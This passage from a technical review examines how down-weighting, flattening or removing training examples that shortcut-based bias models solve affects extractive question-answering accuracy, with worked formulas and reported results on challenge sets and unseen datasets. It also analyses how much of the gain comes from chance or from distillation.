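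penalty = λ × *H*(*b*<sup>*g*</sup>, rescaled to add up to 1)

*H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the candidates. With the example's bias model, the entropy is 1.10 when *g* is 0, 0.64 when *g* is 1 and 0.16 when *g* is 2. Raising *g* therefore lowers the penalty, so training pushes the main model to give the bias model more influence. In the same Adversarial SQuAD experiment, adding the penalty raised the average *g* from 0.13 to 5.16. Such a high value would wipe out the gradient in the three-candidate example, but the bias model in that experiment was very weak. It scored whole sentences by their similarity to the question and gave every word in a sentence the same score, so it needed a large *g* to have much effect.

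The strength of the penalty, λ, is difficult to choose. The best value ranged from 0.005 on some of the synthetic data to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD. Clark and colleagues chose it using the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. The results with the penalty may be too optimistic, because someone working with an unfamiliar dataset could not tune λ this way.

### Flattening a teacher's probabilities

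All of the methods so far weaken the lesson that a biased example teaches when the shortcut is right. Confidence regularisation changes the lesson. The method comes from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, and is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities instead of from the single correct label. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and learns from the full dataset in the ordinary way. Before the student sees the teacher's probabilities *t*<sub>k</sub>, the method flattens them according to the bias weight:

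*s*<sub>k</sub> = *t*<sub>k</sub><sup>1−β</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *t*<sub>j</sub><sup>1−β</sup>

loss = −Σ<sub>k</sub> *s*<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>

A bias weight β of 0 leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged, and a weight of 1 makes every candidate equally likely. With β = 0.8, the teacher's probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 become about 0.47, 0.28 and 0.24. The first candidate is still the most likely, but its probability is now slightly below one half.

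The push on each score is now the target minus the student's current probability. For the correct candidate this is 0.47 − 0.60 = −0.13, so training lowers its score. If the student had given that candidate a probability of 0.20, the push would have been +0.27 and training would have raised its score. A biased example therefore still teaches the student which answer is best, but discourages very high confidence. Under product of experts, the student would learn almost nothing from the example once the bias model was confident and right.

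The effect of flattening depends heavily on the number of candidates, and a passage has far more than three. Suppose a passage has 150 words, and the teacher gives the correct start 0.90 and divides the remaining 0.10 evenly among the other 149. Raising those 149 tiny probabilities to the power 0.2 makes each much larger, so after flattening, the correct start has a probability of only 0.03. A real teacher would concentrate the remaining probability on a few words, so the effect would usually be smaller. Even so, a bias weight that is moderate for a task with three labels may be severe for extractive question answering, since the method originated in other tasks.

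Utama and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method has no settings to tune, since challenge sets rarely come with separate data for tuning. However, the method requires an additional round of training. Training the student requires a finished teacher as well as a bias model, so the three cannot easily be trained together.

### Do the weights have a lasting effect?

Multiplying an example's loss by a constant changes the size of its gradient but not the direction. A network large enough to fit every training example may reach much the same solution whatever the weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that this happens in networks trained without regularisation, which constrains a model to keep it simple. The weights affected the model early in training, but their influence faded over the epochs. A small replication on image classification,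 *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern. The weights continued to matter under L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, but not under dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Neither result concerns question answering, and fine-tuning usually stops early. Wu and colleagues train for only two epochs, which probably leaves little time for the effect of the weights to fade. But the results suggest that the length of training could affect simple weighting and focal loss in a way that it would not affect removal and confidence regularisation, since a deleted example never returns and a flattened target stays flat.

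A fading effect may be welcome in other cases. In their work on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues deliberately weaken the debiasing as training proceeds so that the model can eventually learn from all of its data. They raise the bias model's probabilities to a power α, which falls steadily from 1 to a chosen minimum, and then rescale them. In the three-candidate example, an α of 0.5 would lower the bias model's 0.8 to 0.59 and raise the push under simple weighting from 0.08 to 0.17. If α falls too far, the model may still learn the shortcut, so they recommend a minimum close to 1.

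### Combining several bias models

A dataset usually has more than one shortcut, so the methods above need a way to combine bias models, and Mahabadi and colleagues offer two. Their joint product of experts multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of every bias model, which counts the same evidence several times if the bias models overlap. If four bias models all gave 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the push in the example would shrink from 0.40 to 0.0002, effectively removing that training example. Their joint focal loss is gentler because it averages the bias models' predictions, but a training example still loses weight if only one of the four solves it.

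Both approaches could discard much of the training signal. Utama and colleagues had this problem with only one bias model, when they applied confidence regularisation to a dataset of question pairs, some of which are paraphrases. The bias model solved almost 80% of the training examples, and gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of them. As a result, most of the targets were close to uniform, and the student model had little to learn from.

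Multi-bias weighting, the method of Wu and colleagues, guards against this in two ways. The first is a dataset factor for each bias model:

*F* = 1 − EM(bias model) / EM(teacher)

The factor is near 1 for a shortcut that rarely works and near 0 for one that works almost as often as the teacher does. A common shortcut therefore loses most of its influence over the example weights. Although a model is most likely to learn such a shortcut, down-weighting it fully would affect too many examples.

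The second is a minimum. For each example, the method multiplies each bias model's weight by its dataset factor and keeps the smallest of the results:

*F*<sub>B</sub> = min over bias models of (*F* × β)

This worked example for Natural Questions assumes a teacher EM of 80 and uses invented bias weights for one example that all four bias models solve. The EM column gives the percentage of training examples that each bias model answered correctly.

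| Bias model | EM | Dataset factor | Bias weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question word | 47.5 | 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Similar sentence | 51.0 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| No question | 38.5 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Shallow | 38.7 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.31 |

The smallest product is 0.26, so this is the example's final weight. Wu and colleagues use it in two variants of the loss, both of which train the student on a teacher's probabilities. Mb-WL multiplies the loss by 1 − *F*<sub>B</sub>:

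loss = (1 − *F*<sub>B</sub>) × KL(teacher, student)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Mb-CR is confidence regularisation with *F*<sub>B</sub> in place of β, so it flattens the teacher's probabilities by raising them to the power 1 − *F*<sub>B</sub> and does not scale down the loss. Wang and Lee (2026) reused the bias weights with confidence regularisation, using their own model trained without debiasing as the teacher.

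With the teacher and student from the three-candidate example, plain distillation gives a push of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Mb-WL reduces the push to 0.30 × 0.74 = 0.22, and Mb-CR reduces it to 0.21 by lowering the target from 0.90 to 0.81, so the two variants are almost equally strong here. Wu and colleagues expect Mb-WL to have the stronger effect because it applies the weights more directly, but the reverse could be true in a long passage. At a weight of 0.36, Mb-CR would lower the target for the correct start to 0.76 with these three candidates, and to 0.40 in the 150-word passage where the teacher's remaining probability is spread evenly. Mb-WL would reduce the push by 36% in both cases.

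Because the method takes the minimum across four bias models, an example loses weight only if all four solve it, which happens for 23.2% of Natural Questions but only 3.4% of SQuAD. These figures require both the start and end of the answer to be right. The two ends have separate weights, so a few more examples may lose weight at one end only. If any bias model prefers the wrong word, even narrowly, the minimum is 0 and the example keeps its full weight. Adding bias models for more shortcuts therefore reduces the down-weighting.

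The weight any example can lose is also limited. A bias weight cannot exceed 1, so the final weight cannot exceed the smallest dataset factor. In the worked example, that factor is the similar-sentence model's 0.36, so no Natural Questions example can lose more than about 36% of its weight. Even if all the affected examples, which make up 23.2% of the training data, lost that much, the data's total weight would fall by only about 8%. For SQuAD, with the same assumed teacher, it would fall by about 1%. These changes are small, at least for Mb-WL, and distillation itself might well affect the student more.

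The exact ceiling depends on the teacher's EM, and Wu and colleagues do not say which data they used to measure it. Their ordinary model scored 63.7 on held-out Natural Questions examples, which would lower the ceiling to about 20%. If they measured EM on the teacher's own training examples, the score could be much higher, and a perfect score would raise the ceiling to 49%. On HotpotQA, the similar-sentence model solves 56.5% of the training examples, while an ordinary model scores 55.5 on held-out questions. Using that held-out score would make the dataset factor slightly negative, which is a reason to doubt that they used held-out data.

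Wu and colleagues say they do not use a shortcut for debiasing when its factor is 0. The formula does this only if that shortcut's bias model is left out of the minimum. If it were included, every example would get a final weight of 0, which would switch off debiasing for the other shortcuts too. Even with that exclusion, a shortcut whose factor is close to zero would suppress nearly all of the down-weighting.

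## Does down-weighting raise accuracy on unseen datasets?

Down-weighting can raise accuracy on unseen datasets, but the gain depends heavily on the kind of test. On extractive question-answering challenge sets that target a known shortcut, scores have risen by up to nine points. On question-answering datasets collected independently for other purposes, the largest average gain is a little over two points, and most average gains are below one point.

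### Gains on challenge sets

Clark and colleagues trained a version of BiDAF on SQuAD and tested it on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage. Their bias model scores each sentence by its TF-IDF similarity to the question, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The plain version of this bias model compares all words, and the filtered version ignores pronouns and numbers. The table gives F1 with each version.

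| Training method | AddSent, plain | AddOneSent, plain | AddSent, filtered | AddOneSent, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 53.9 | 42.5 | 53.9 |
| Simple weighting | 42.7 | 53.8 | 41.6 | 53.1 |
| Product of experts | 44.4 | 55.7 | 47.2 | 57.7 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.0 | 53.5 | 42.3 | 53.5 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 48.3 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 60.7 |

Simple weighting did not help, probably because this bias model gives every word in a sentence the same probability. A SQuAD sentence has about 27 words on average, so even if the bias model puts all its probability on the right sentence, the correct starting word gets only about 0.04. The example then keeps about 96% of its weight, which makes simple weighting almost the same as ordinary training. Product of experts can still learn from this bias model because it compares the probabilities of words in different sentences.

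The learned-mixin without the penalty is also close to ordinary training, since it makes little use of the bias model. The first, second and fourth rows therefore amount to five runs of nearly the same model. Their AddSent scores range from 41.6 to 42.7, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. The other two methods gain more than that, between 1.8 and 9.3 points.

However, the largest gains depend on knowledge of the test set. Clark and colleagues filtered out pronouns and numbers because the misleading sentences never repeat those words from the question. On AddSent, this filtering added 2.8 points to the gain from product of experts and 3.5 to the gain from the penalised learned-mixin. They also tuned the strength of the penalty on the test set. For someone who knows about the shortcut but has not seen the test, the fairest estimate of the gain is probably 1.9 points,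 from product of experts with the plain bias model.

The same researchers built a second challenge set, TriviaQA-CP (for "changing priors"), by sorting TriviaQA questions by whether the answer is a person, a location or something else. They removed location questions from the training data and tested only on location questions, then did the same with person questions. A model trained without location questions may learn that places are never the answer. The bias model is given only the type of each named entity in the passage, so it can learn which types tend to be answers but little else. The table gives EM on the held-out question type.

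| Training method | Location | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2 | 39.7 |
| Simple weighting | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| Product of experts | 44.4 | 40.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 47.8 | 44.4 |

Product of experts gained 3.2 points on locations but only 0.9 on people. With 2,865 test questions about people, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gain on people could easily be chance. Clark and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble telling people from other named entities, such as organisations, and so never learned a strong bias against people. The penalised learned-mixin gained more on both sets, but its penalty was again tuned on the test data.

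No method was best on every task tested. On HANS, a language-inference challenge set where word overlap is misleading, simple weighting raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, the largest gain of any method. On questions about images, simple weighting and product of experts each gained less than one point, while the learned-mixin gained 9.5 points without the penalty and 12.9 with it.

Wang and Lee report much smaller gains on Adversarial SQuAD for ELECTRA-small, which they trained on SQuAD with confidence regularisation and Wu and colleagues' bias weights. EM rose from 52.8 to 53.5 on AddSent and from 62.5 to 63.1 on AddOneSent, and F1 rose by 1.0 and 1.3 points. They mention no repeated runs. EM on ordinary SQuAD questions also rose by 0.9 points, so the model may have become slightly better overall without becoming more resistant to misleading sentences.

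Wang and Lee did not train a second student on unflattened probabilities for comparison, so it is also unclear how much of this gain came from debiasing. If they combined the bias weights by taking the minimum, as Wu and colleagues do, the flattening would affect only about 3% of SQuAD examples. Wang and Lee also examined 100 of the original model's errors on the two challenge sets and attributed 61 to word matching. Their full set of changes, which seems to include training on additional datasets, corrected only four of the 61.

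Adversarial SQuAD appears in so many of these studies partly because there are few alternatives. Ho and colleagues consider the lack of public challenge sets one of the two main problems in this area. Of the 15 adversarial methods they list for reading comprehension, nine alter SQuAD or its successor. They also rate the sentences that AddSent inserts as unnatural, and success on such data may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) cites earlier work in which training on adversarially collected examples improved accuracy on other adversarial datasets but lowered it on out-of-domain ones.

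### Results on six unseen datasets

Wu and colleagues ran the most extensive test on independently collected data. They fine-tuned BERT-base either on Natural Questions alone or on five of the MRQA training datasets together, then tested it on six other datasets without further training. The table gives EM for ordinary training and for the two variants of multi-bias weighting, Mb-WL and Mb-CR.

| Test dataset | Natural Questions: ordinary | Mb-WL | Mb-CR | Five datasets: ordinary | Mb-WL | Mb-CR |
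|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 19.10 | 21.76 | 21.29 | 29.34 | 29.27 | 28.14 |
| RACE | 20.47 | 22.85 | 23.00 | 30.86 | 30.12 | 29.82 |
| BioASQ | 34.91 | 36.10 | 36.44 | 46.94 | 49.60 | 50.20 |
| TextbookQA | 30.94 | 33.87 | 34.66 | 39.06 | 43.38 | 44.58 |
| RelationExtraction | 63.74 | 63.06 | 64.01 | 73.93 | 73.64 | 72.96 |
| DuoRC | 34.78 | 36.64 | 38.71 | 44.37 | 46.17 | 45.64 |
| Average | 33.99 | 35.71 | 36.35 | 44.08 | 45.36 | 45.22 |

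For models trained on Natural Questions, Mb-WL raised the average by 1.72 points and Mb-CR raised it by 2.36. The gains were fairly even across the test datasets, except for RelationExtraction, which barely changed.

With five training datasets, the averages rose by 1.28 points with Mb-WL and 1.14 with Mb-CR, but the gains varied much more across datasets. Both variants lowered EM on DROP, RACE and RelationExtraction. Without TextbookQA, the average gains would be only 0.7 points with Mb-WL and 0.3 with Mb-CR.

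It is not clear why TextbookQA benefits so much. One possible reason is the length of its passages, which average 657 tokens. Wu and colleagues split any text that exceeds BERT's limit of 512 tokens, so the model has to choose between candidate answers from separate pieces. A student trained on a teacher's probabilities might give more accurate confidence scores and so choose better. DuoRC, the only other test dataset with passages that average more than 512 tokens, also improved in all four comparisons. But so did BioASQ, whose passages are much shorter, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

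The gains come partly from finding answers that the model had previously missed, not only from choosing better boundaries for answers it had already found. Better boundaries alone would have raised F1 less than EM, because F1 already gives partial credit for overlapping answers. Average F1 instead rose by about 2.0 and 2.2 points after training on Natural Questions, and by 1.3 and 1.2 after training on all five datasets.

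Wu and colleagues also tested two earlier methods using the same bias weights. Confidence regularisation based only on the similar-sentence model raised average EM by 0.29 points after training on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.39 points after training on all five datasets. Debiased focal loss, which averaged all four bias models, raised average EM by 0.36 points in both settings.

Multi-bias weighting is clearly ahead in the first setting, but in the second its lead depends on the measure. Debiased focal loss averaged 55.5 F1 after training on five datasets, compared with 55.7 for Mb-WL and 55.5 for Mb-CR. The methods also differ in more than their weights, because debiased focal loss as originally designed has no teacher.

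Accuracy on RelationExtraction did not improve, perhaps because the shortcuts also work there. The similar-sentence bias model trained on Natural Questions answers 57.6% of RelationExtraction questions correctly, compared with 15% to 26% on the other five datasets. Wu and colleagues had predicted that debiasing would not help on a test set with the same shortcuts as the training data. However, RelationExtraction passages are so short that this bias model often receives the whole passage, so its higher accuracy there may have little to do with a shortcut.

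Shared shortcuts are a wider problem for tests of this kind. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked models trained on SQuAD by their accuracy on an unseen dataset, then by how much their accuracy on SQuAD fell when a known shortcut did not apply. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

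Among the unseen datasets, agreement was about 0.8 for TriviaQA and 0.75 for NewsQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. It was 0.70 for held-out SQuAD questions. Štefánik and colleagues also trained models on the unseen datasets themselves. Those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost 15% to 16% of their accuracy when SQuAD's shortcuts did not apply, compared with about 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. Models therefore seem to learn SQuAD's shortcuts from these datasets too.

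They did not examine any of the six test datasets that Wu and colleagues used. But the results suggest that accuracy on an unseen dataset can be a poor measure of how much a model relies on shortcuts. A model that has stopped using a shortcut could even lose accuracy on a dataset where the shortcut still works.

### Could the gains be chance?

A different sample of test questions would have given somewhat different scores. For a test set of *n* questions, of which a model answers a proportion *p* correctly, the standard error is

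√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With ordinary training on Natural Questions, the model answers 19.1% of DROP's 1,503 questions correctly, which gives a standard error of 1.0 points. The standard errors on the other five datasets range from 0.9 points for RelationExtraction to about 1.5 for RACE. Taking the square root of the sum of the six squared errors and dividing by six gives a standard error of about 0.5 points for the six-dataset average.

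Comparing two models involves two such errors. If they were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7. It should be smaller because both models answer the same questions. For example, it would be about 0.4 if exactly one of the two models were right on 15% of the questions. But questions about the same passage are not independent, which makes the true error somewhat larger.

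Using the more cautious standard error of 0.7, the gains after training on Natural Questions are 2.5 and 3.4 standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain them. The gains after training on all five datasets are only about 1.7 and 1.5 standard errors. In both settings, the EM gains of the two earlier methods are at most about half a standard error.

Training adds a second source of chance, because the same method produces a slightly different model each time. Wu and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so their results do not show how much accuracy varies between runs. This variation can be much larger on out-of-domain tests than on in-domain ones. When Sanh and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT model on language inference six times, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.3 points on the original task and 6.2 points on the half of HANS where the word-overlap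 shortcut gives the wrong answer.

An average over six ordinary datasets should vary far less than that, but even a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs would raise the total standard error of the difference to about 1.0. The gain from Mb-WL after training on Natural Questions would then be about 1.7 standard errors, and the gain from Mb-CR about 2.4. These two results are also not fully independent, because both use the same baseline run, and an unusually low score on that run would inflate both gains.

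The results from other training data are better evidence of a real effect. Wu and colleagues trained on each of the five datasets separately and on all five together, giving six settings with separate baselines. Mb-WL raised the out-of-domain average in all six, and Mb-CR in five. If Mb-WL had no effect, six gains out of six would happen by chance about once in 64 times, though this figure is rough because all six settings use the same test questions. These results suggest that the full method, including distillation, does improve accuracy on unseen datasets, but usually by less than the two points found with Natural Questions.

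### Removing examples outright

The best evidence on removing biased examples comes from tasks other than extractive question answering. The closest of these tasks is QNLI, which is built from SQuAD and in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa-large, a larger and more thoroughly pre-trained relative of BERT, on all of QNLI. After each pass through the data, they recorded the probability the model gave to each example's correct label.

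An example is easy if this probability is consistently high, hard if it is consistently low, and ambiguous if it varies a lot between passes. They then trained new models on a third of the data and tested them on a version of Adversarial SQuAD. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation over three runs.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All examples | 81.7 ± 0.6 |
| Random third | 78.3 ± 0.4 |
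| Hardest third | 83.3 ± 0.6 |
| Most ambiguous third | 83.9 ± 0.2 |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the examples beat training on all of them by 2.2 points, and beat training on a random third by 5.6. The difference is large compared with the variation between runs. But this method removes easy examples regardless of what makes them easy, so it does not directly test removing biased ones. Also, the test is a challenge set built from SQuAD, the source of the training data.

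Removing too many easy examples can also make training fail. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on smaller subsets of WinoGrande, a dataset in which the model decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Training worked with the most ambiguous 25% of examples, but with 17% or less the model did no better than guessing. When they replaced a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples, training worked again. Some easy examples therefore seem necessary for training to work, even though many of them may be biased.

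The AFLite algorithm removes predictable examples more directly. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) first train a large model on a small share of the data and use it to turn every remaining example into a vector. They train many simple linear classifiers on random subsets of these vectors and use each classifier to predict the labels of the examples outside its subset. An example's predictability score is the share of its predicted labels that are correct. The algorithm removes the most predictable examples, recalculates the scores and repeats.

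They used AFLite to cut SNLI, a language-inference dataset, from 550,000 examples to 182,000. HANS tests three versions of the word-overlap shortcut, in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, an unbroken run of the premise's words, or a complete phrase from it. The table gives RoBERTa-large's average accuracy over five runs on the HANS examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

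| Version of the shortcut | All examples | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| Unbroken run | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Complete phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

Filtering beat training on the full dataset by 6 to 18 points, although the 18-point gain is uncertain because its standard deviation was 15 points. On seven other categories of language-inference test, filtering changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points. As with down-weighting, the large gains came on a challenge set that targets a particular shortcut.

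Le Bras and colleagues also applied AFLite to QNLI, but they report results only on questions from the same filtered dataset, so their results do not show whether removing examples helps on unseen datasets. Swayamdipta and colleagues used AFLite to keep a third of the WinoGrande training examples and tested on an older dataset for the same task. Accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 86.0% for the full training set and 85.6% for a random third. The standard deviation of the AFLite result was 0.6 points, so its advantage over the full training set could be due to chance.

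In image classification, removing training examples greatly reduced accuracy. Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to select 40% of the ImageNet photo collection for training, then tested on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult images. Accuracy was 10.4%, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on the full collection. They suggest that language models, having already learned a lot from general text, can do without more of their training examples than image models can.

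An experiment that changed the mix of training questions provides indirect evidence for extractive question answering. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) reports that BiDAF scored 69 F1 on challenging questions when its training data contained no shortcut questions, and 55 when 90% of the data were shortcut questions. This suggests that a high share of shortcut questions hurts performance on challenging ones. But removing shortcut questions from an existing dataset would also shrink it, and the experiment does not show whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of data.

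## Do the gains come from relying less on shortcuts?

The gains probably come only in part from relying less on shortcuts. The usual explanation is that down-weighting biased examples reduces a model's reliance on shortcuts, which makes it more accurate on datasets where those shortcuts fail. This explanation is fairly safe for challenge sets, which measure reliance on one shortcut almost directly. It is much weaker for datasets that other people collected for their own purposes. The most successful method on those datasets also uses distillation, which may account for much of its gain. Direct measurements also show that reliance on shortcuts can change independently of out-of-domain accuracy.

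### Weighting or distillation?

Multi-bias weighting differs from ordinary training in two ways: the student learns from a teacher's probabilities, and biased examples influence it less. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained a version of Mb-WL on Natural Questions with the correct answers in place of the teacher's probabilities. Average out-of-domain EM fell by 1.95 points. The full method had gained only 1.72 points over ordinary training, so the weights alone changed EM by

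1.72 − 1.95 = −0.23 points.

The weights did better on F1, where removing distillation cut the full method's gain from 1.96 points to 0.62. Neither this gain nor the EM difference is clearly different from zero, since the choice of test questions alone gives the EM difference a standard error of up to 0.7. Debiased focal loss, which also has no teacher, did about as well with the same bias models, gaining 0.36 EM and 0.55 F1.

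Utama and colleagues ran a similar experiment with confidence regularisation on natural language inference. The table shows both experiments, with HANS accuracy in the last column.

| Training method | Six unseen QA datasets, EM | Six unseen QA datasets, F1 | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.99 | 45.35 | 61.1 |
| Distillation only | not reported | not reported | 64.4 |
| Weighting only | 33.76 | 45.96 | 65.3 |
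| Both | 35.71 | 47.30 | 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues measured how much distillation adds to a model already trained with example weights. The table has no result for a student trained by plain distillation, so we can't tell how much the weights add to distillation.

Their NewsQA results nearly provide this control. Mb-WL and Mb-CR change an example only if all four bias models solve it, which happens for 1% of NewsQA examples, so both variants amount to plain distillation there. Mb-WL raised the out-of-domain average by 0.49 points and Mb-CR lowered it by 0.10. Because the two methods are nearly identical on this dataset, most of the 0.6-point difference is probably chance variation in training. On SQuAD, where 3.4% of examples are affected, the gains were 0.69 and 0.76 points.

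Plain distillation therefore seems to add roughly half a point on these two datasets. If it added the same on Natural Questions, the weights would account for more than one point of the gain there, even though they did not improve EM without distillation. The weights may help only when combined with a teacher. Alternatively, distillation may help more on Natural Questions than elsewhere, or one of these single runs may have been unusual.

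Another ablation casts doubt on the idea that the gain depends on targeting the right examples. Wu and colleagues trained Mb-WL on Natural Questions with one bias model at a time. This affects many more examples, because each bias model solves between 38.5% and 51.0% of the dataset, while only 23.2% is solved by all four. The gain fell to between 0.7 and 1.0 points but was similar for every bias model. A benefit from distillation would produce this pattern, although overlap between the examples the bias models solve could also explain it.

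The case for weighting is stronger on HANS. Distillation alone raised accuracy by 3.3 points, weighting alone by 4.2 and the full method by 8.0, slightly more than the two separate gains combined. Utama and colleagues give no standard deviations for the two partial methods, but those for ordinary training and the full method are 1.1 and 1.2 points, so it is uncertain whether weighting beat distillation.

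The "weighting only" row also uses some information from the teacher. Each example's weight is the teacher's flattened probability for the correct label, divided by the total for the batch. In the earlier three-candidate case, a bias weight of 0.8 lowers this probability from 0.90 to 0.47, so the biased example counts about half as much as an unbiased one. But an unbiased example would count even less if the teacher gave its correct label a probability of only 0.20. Some of the 4.2 points may therefore come from giving less weight to difficult or mislabelled examples.

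It is unclear why distillation helps, since an ordinary teacher could learn the shortcuts and pass them on to the student. Utama and colleagues attribute its effect to regularisation. In question answering, a simpler reason may be that the teacher's probabilities show which answer boundaries are nearly right. For the Sony question, a teacher might give "November" a start probability of 0.80 and "In" a probability of 0.15. The student would learn that "In" is nearly right, whereas the usual label does not distinguish it from any other wrong word. This could help on datasets with different conventions for where answers begin. It would also fit the finding that removing distillation lowered EM more than F1, but Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

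### Measuring shortcut reliance

Out-of-domain accuracy cannot show whether a model has stopped using a shortcut. Mikula and colleagues measure reliance on a shortcut by comparing a model's accuracy on the SQuAD validation examples that the shortcut makes easy with its accuracy on the rest. They divide the examples by seven features: the answer's distance from the nearest question word, the number of words the question and passage share, the position of the answer's sentence, keyword similarity, answer length, the number of matching names, and the answer's position relative to the question's subject.

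For each feature, they draw 800 random examples from the easier group, record the model's EM, and repeat this 100 times. They do the same for the harder group. Shortcut reliance is the gap between the low end of the easier group's scores (the 2.5th percentile) and the high end of the harder group's (the 97.5th percentile). If the two ranges overlap, shortcut reliance is zero.

As a result, the measure tends to understate reliance. Suppose a model gets 80% of the easier examples right and 70% of the harder ones. Random samples of 800 would mostly score between about 77% and 83% on the easier examples and between 67% and 73% on the harder ones. Measured reliance is the low end of the first range minus the high end of the second, or about 77 − 73 = 4 points, although the true gap is 10. A true gap of less than about six points would usually count as no reliance.

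A model can also appear to rely less on a shortcut because it has become worse at the easier examples. Mikula and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the harder group, and recommend reading the measure of reliance alongside overall in-domain accuracy.

### Lower reliance without higher accuracy

The same researchers trained BERT on SQuAD with three debiasing methods, targeting one shortcut at a time. The methods were confidence regularisation, the learned-mixin with its entropy penalty, and resampling, which repeats examples from the smaller group until both groups are the same size. For the distance shortcut, 1,651 validation examples are in the harder group and 8,919 are in the easier one. If the training data has the same proportions, each harder example would appear about five times after resampling.

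The table shows the average change in F1 on three other datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to defeat a model trained on SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues give no out-of-domain results for the seventh shortcut, the position of the sentence containing the answer.

| Targeted feature | Resampling | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
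| Distance to question word | +0.6 | −1.3 | +2.8 |
| Shared words | +0.3 | −8.2 | +1.5 |
| Keyword similarity | −0.4 | −5.0 | +2.7 |
| Answer length | −2.7 | −8.0 | +2.4 |
| Matching names | +1.0 | −3.6 | +2.3 |
| Position relative to subject | −1.5 | −5.8 | +2.2 |
| Average | −0.45 | −5.31 | +2.33 |

Lower reliance on shortcuts does not seem to explain the gains, because the methods that reduced it most did not perform best. The learned-mixin reduced reliance the most on average, but had by far the worst out-of-domain results. Resampling was the only method that reduced reliance on every targeted shortcut, but its average F1 barely changed. Confidence regularisation reduced reliance inconsistently, yet it raised average F1 whichever shortcut it targeted.

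In two cases, F1 and reliance on the targeted shortcut rose together. When confidence regularisation targeted distance, F1 rose by 2.8 points and reliance by 1.1. When it targeted shared words, F1 rose by 1.5 points and reliance by 0.9. These increases in reliance are small. If a model gets about 70% of the 1,651 harder distance examples right, that score has a standard error of 1.1 points from the choice of examples alone. It is safer to conclude that F1 rose without a clear fall in reliance than that the method increased reliance.

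The learned-mixin is a less convincing counterexample, because its lower reliance on shortcuts often came with lower accuracy on SQuAD. A model that has become worse overall could easily show a smaller gap between the two groups and score lower on other datasets. Its settings may also have been poor. Mikula and colleagues chose the settings for both the learned-mixin and confidence regularisation while targeting the distance shortcut, and both methods had their best out-of-domain average when targeting that shortcut.

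Resampling is a cleaner test because it has no teacher, bias model or extra settings. Its results resemble those of Wu and colleagues' weighting-only model, with little overall change on unseen datasets. One exception was resampling by the number of matching names, which reduced reliance on that feature and raised F1 on all three datasets, by 1.1, 1.5 and 0.3 points. Accuracy can therefore improve as reliance falls, for at least some shortcuts.

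Confidence regularisation is also the only one of the three methods that uses distillation. This might explain why its gains depended so little on the targeted shortcut, but Mikula and colleagues did not test this by training a student with plain distillation either. They ran each experiment once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Reducing reliance on one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. For each method, Mikula and colleagues took the cases with the largest reductions and measured reliance on the other shortcuts. It rose by an average of 0.31 points with confidence regularisation, 0.38 with resampling and 0.60 with the learned-mixin. For example, a model that stops choosing the date nearest to a question word might start choosing the first date in the passage. Such switching would limit any benefit on new datasets, although the measured increases are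 small compared with the noise in single runs.

### What unseen datasets measure

Even a method that did reduce reliance on shortcuts might not improve accuracy on a given unseen dataset. In the comparison described earlier, Štefánik and colleagues ranked ten models by accuracy on an unseen dataset and by reliance on shortcuts. For TriviaQA, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 40 of the 45 pairs of models (a Kendall's τ of 0.81). For Natural Questions, they agreed on only about 25 pairs (a τ of 0.09), close to the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

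The two rankings disagree for one pair of models. A large DeBERTa model lost 4.1% of its accuracy on average when a shortcut did not apply, compared with 5.0% for a smaller distilled RoBERTa. But the DeBERTa model scored 54.2 EM on Natural Questions, while the RoBERTa model scored 64.6. Someone who used Natural Questions scores to find the model less dependent on shortcuts would choose the wrong one.

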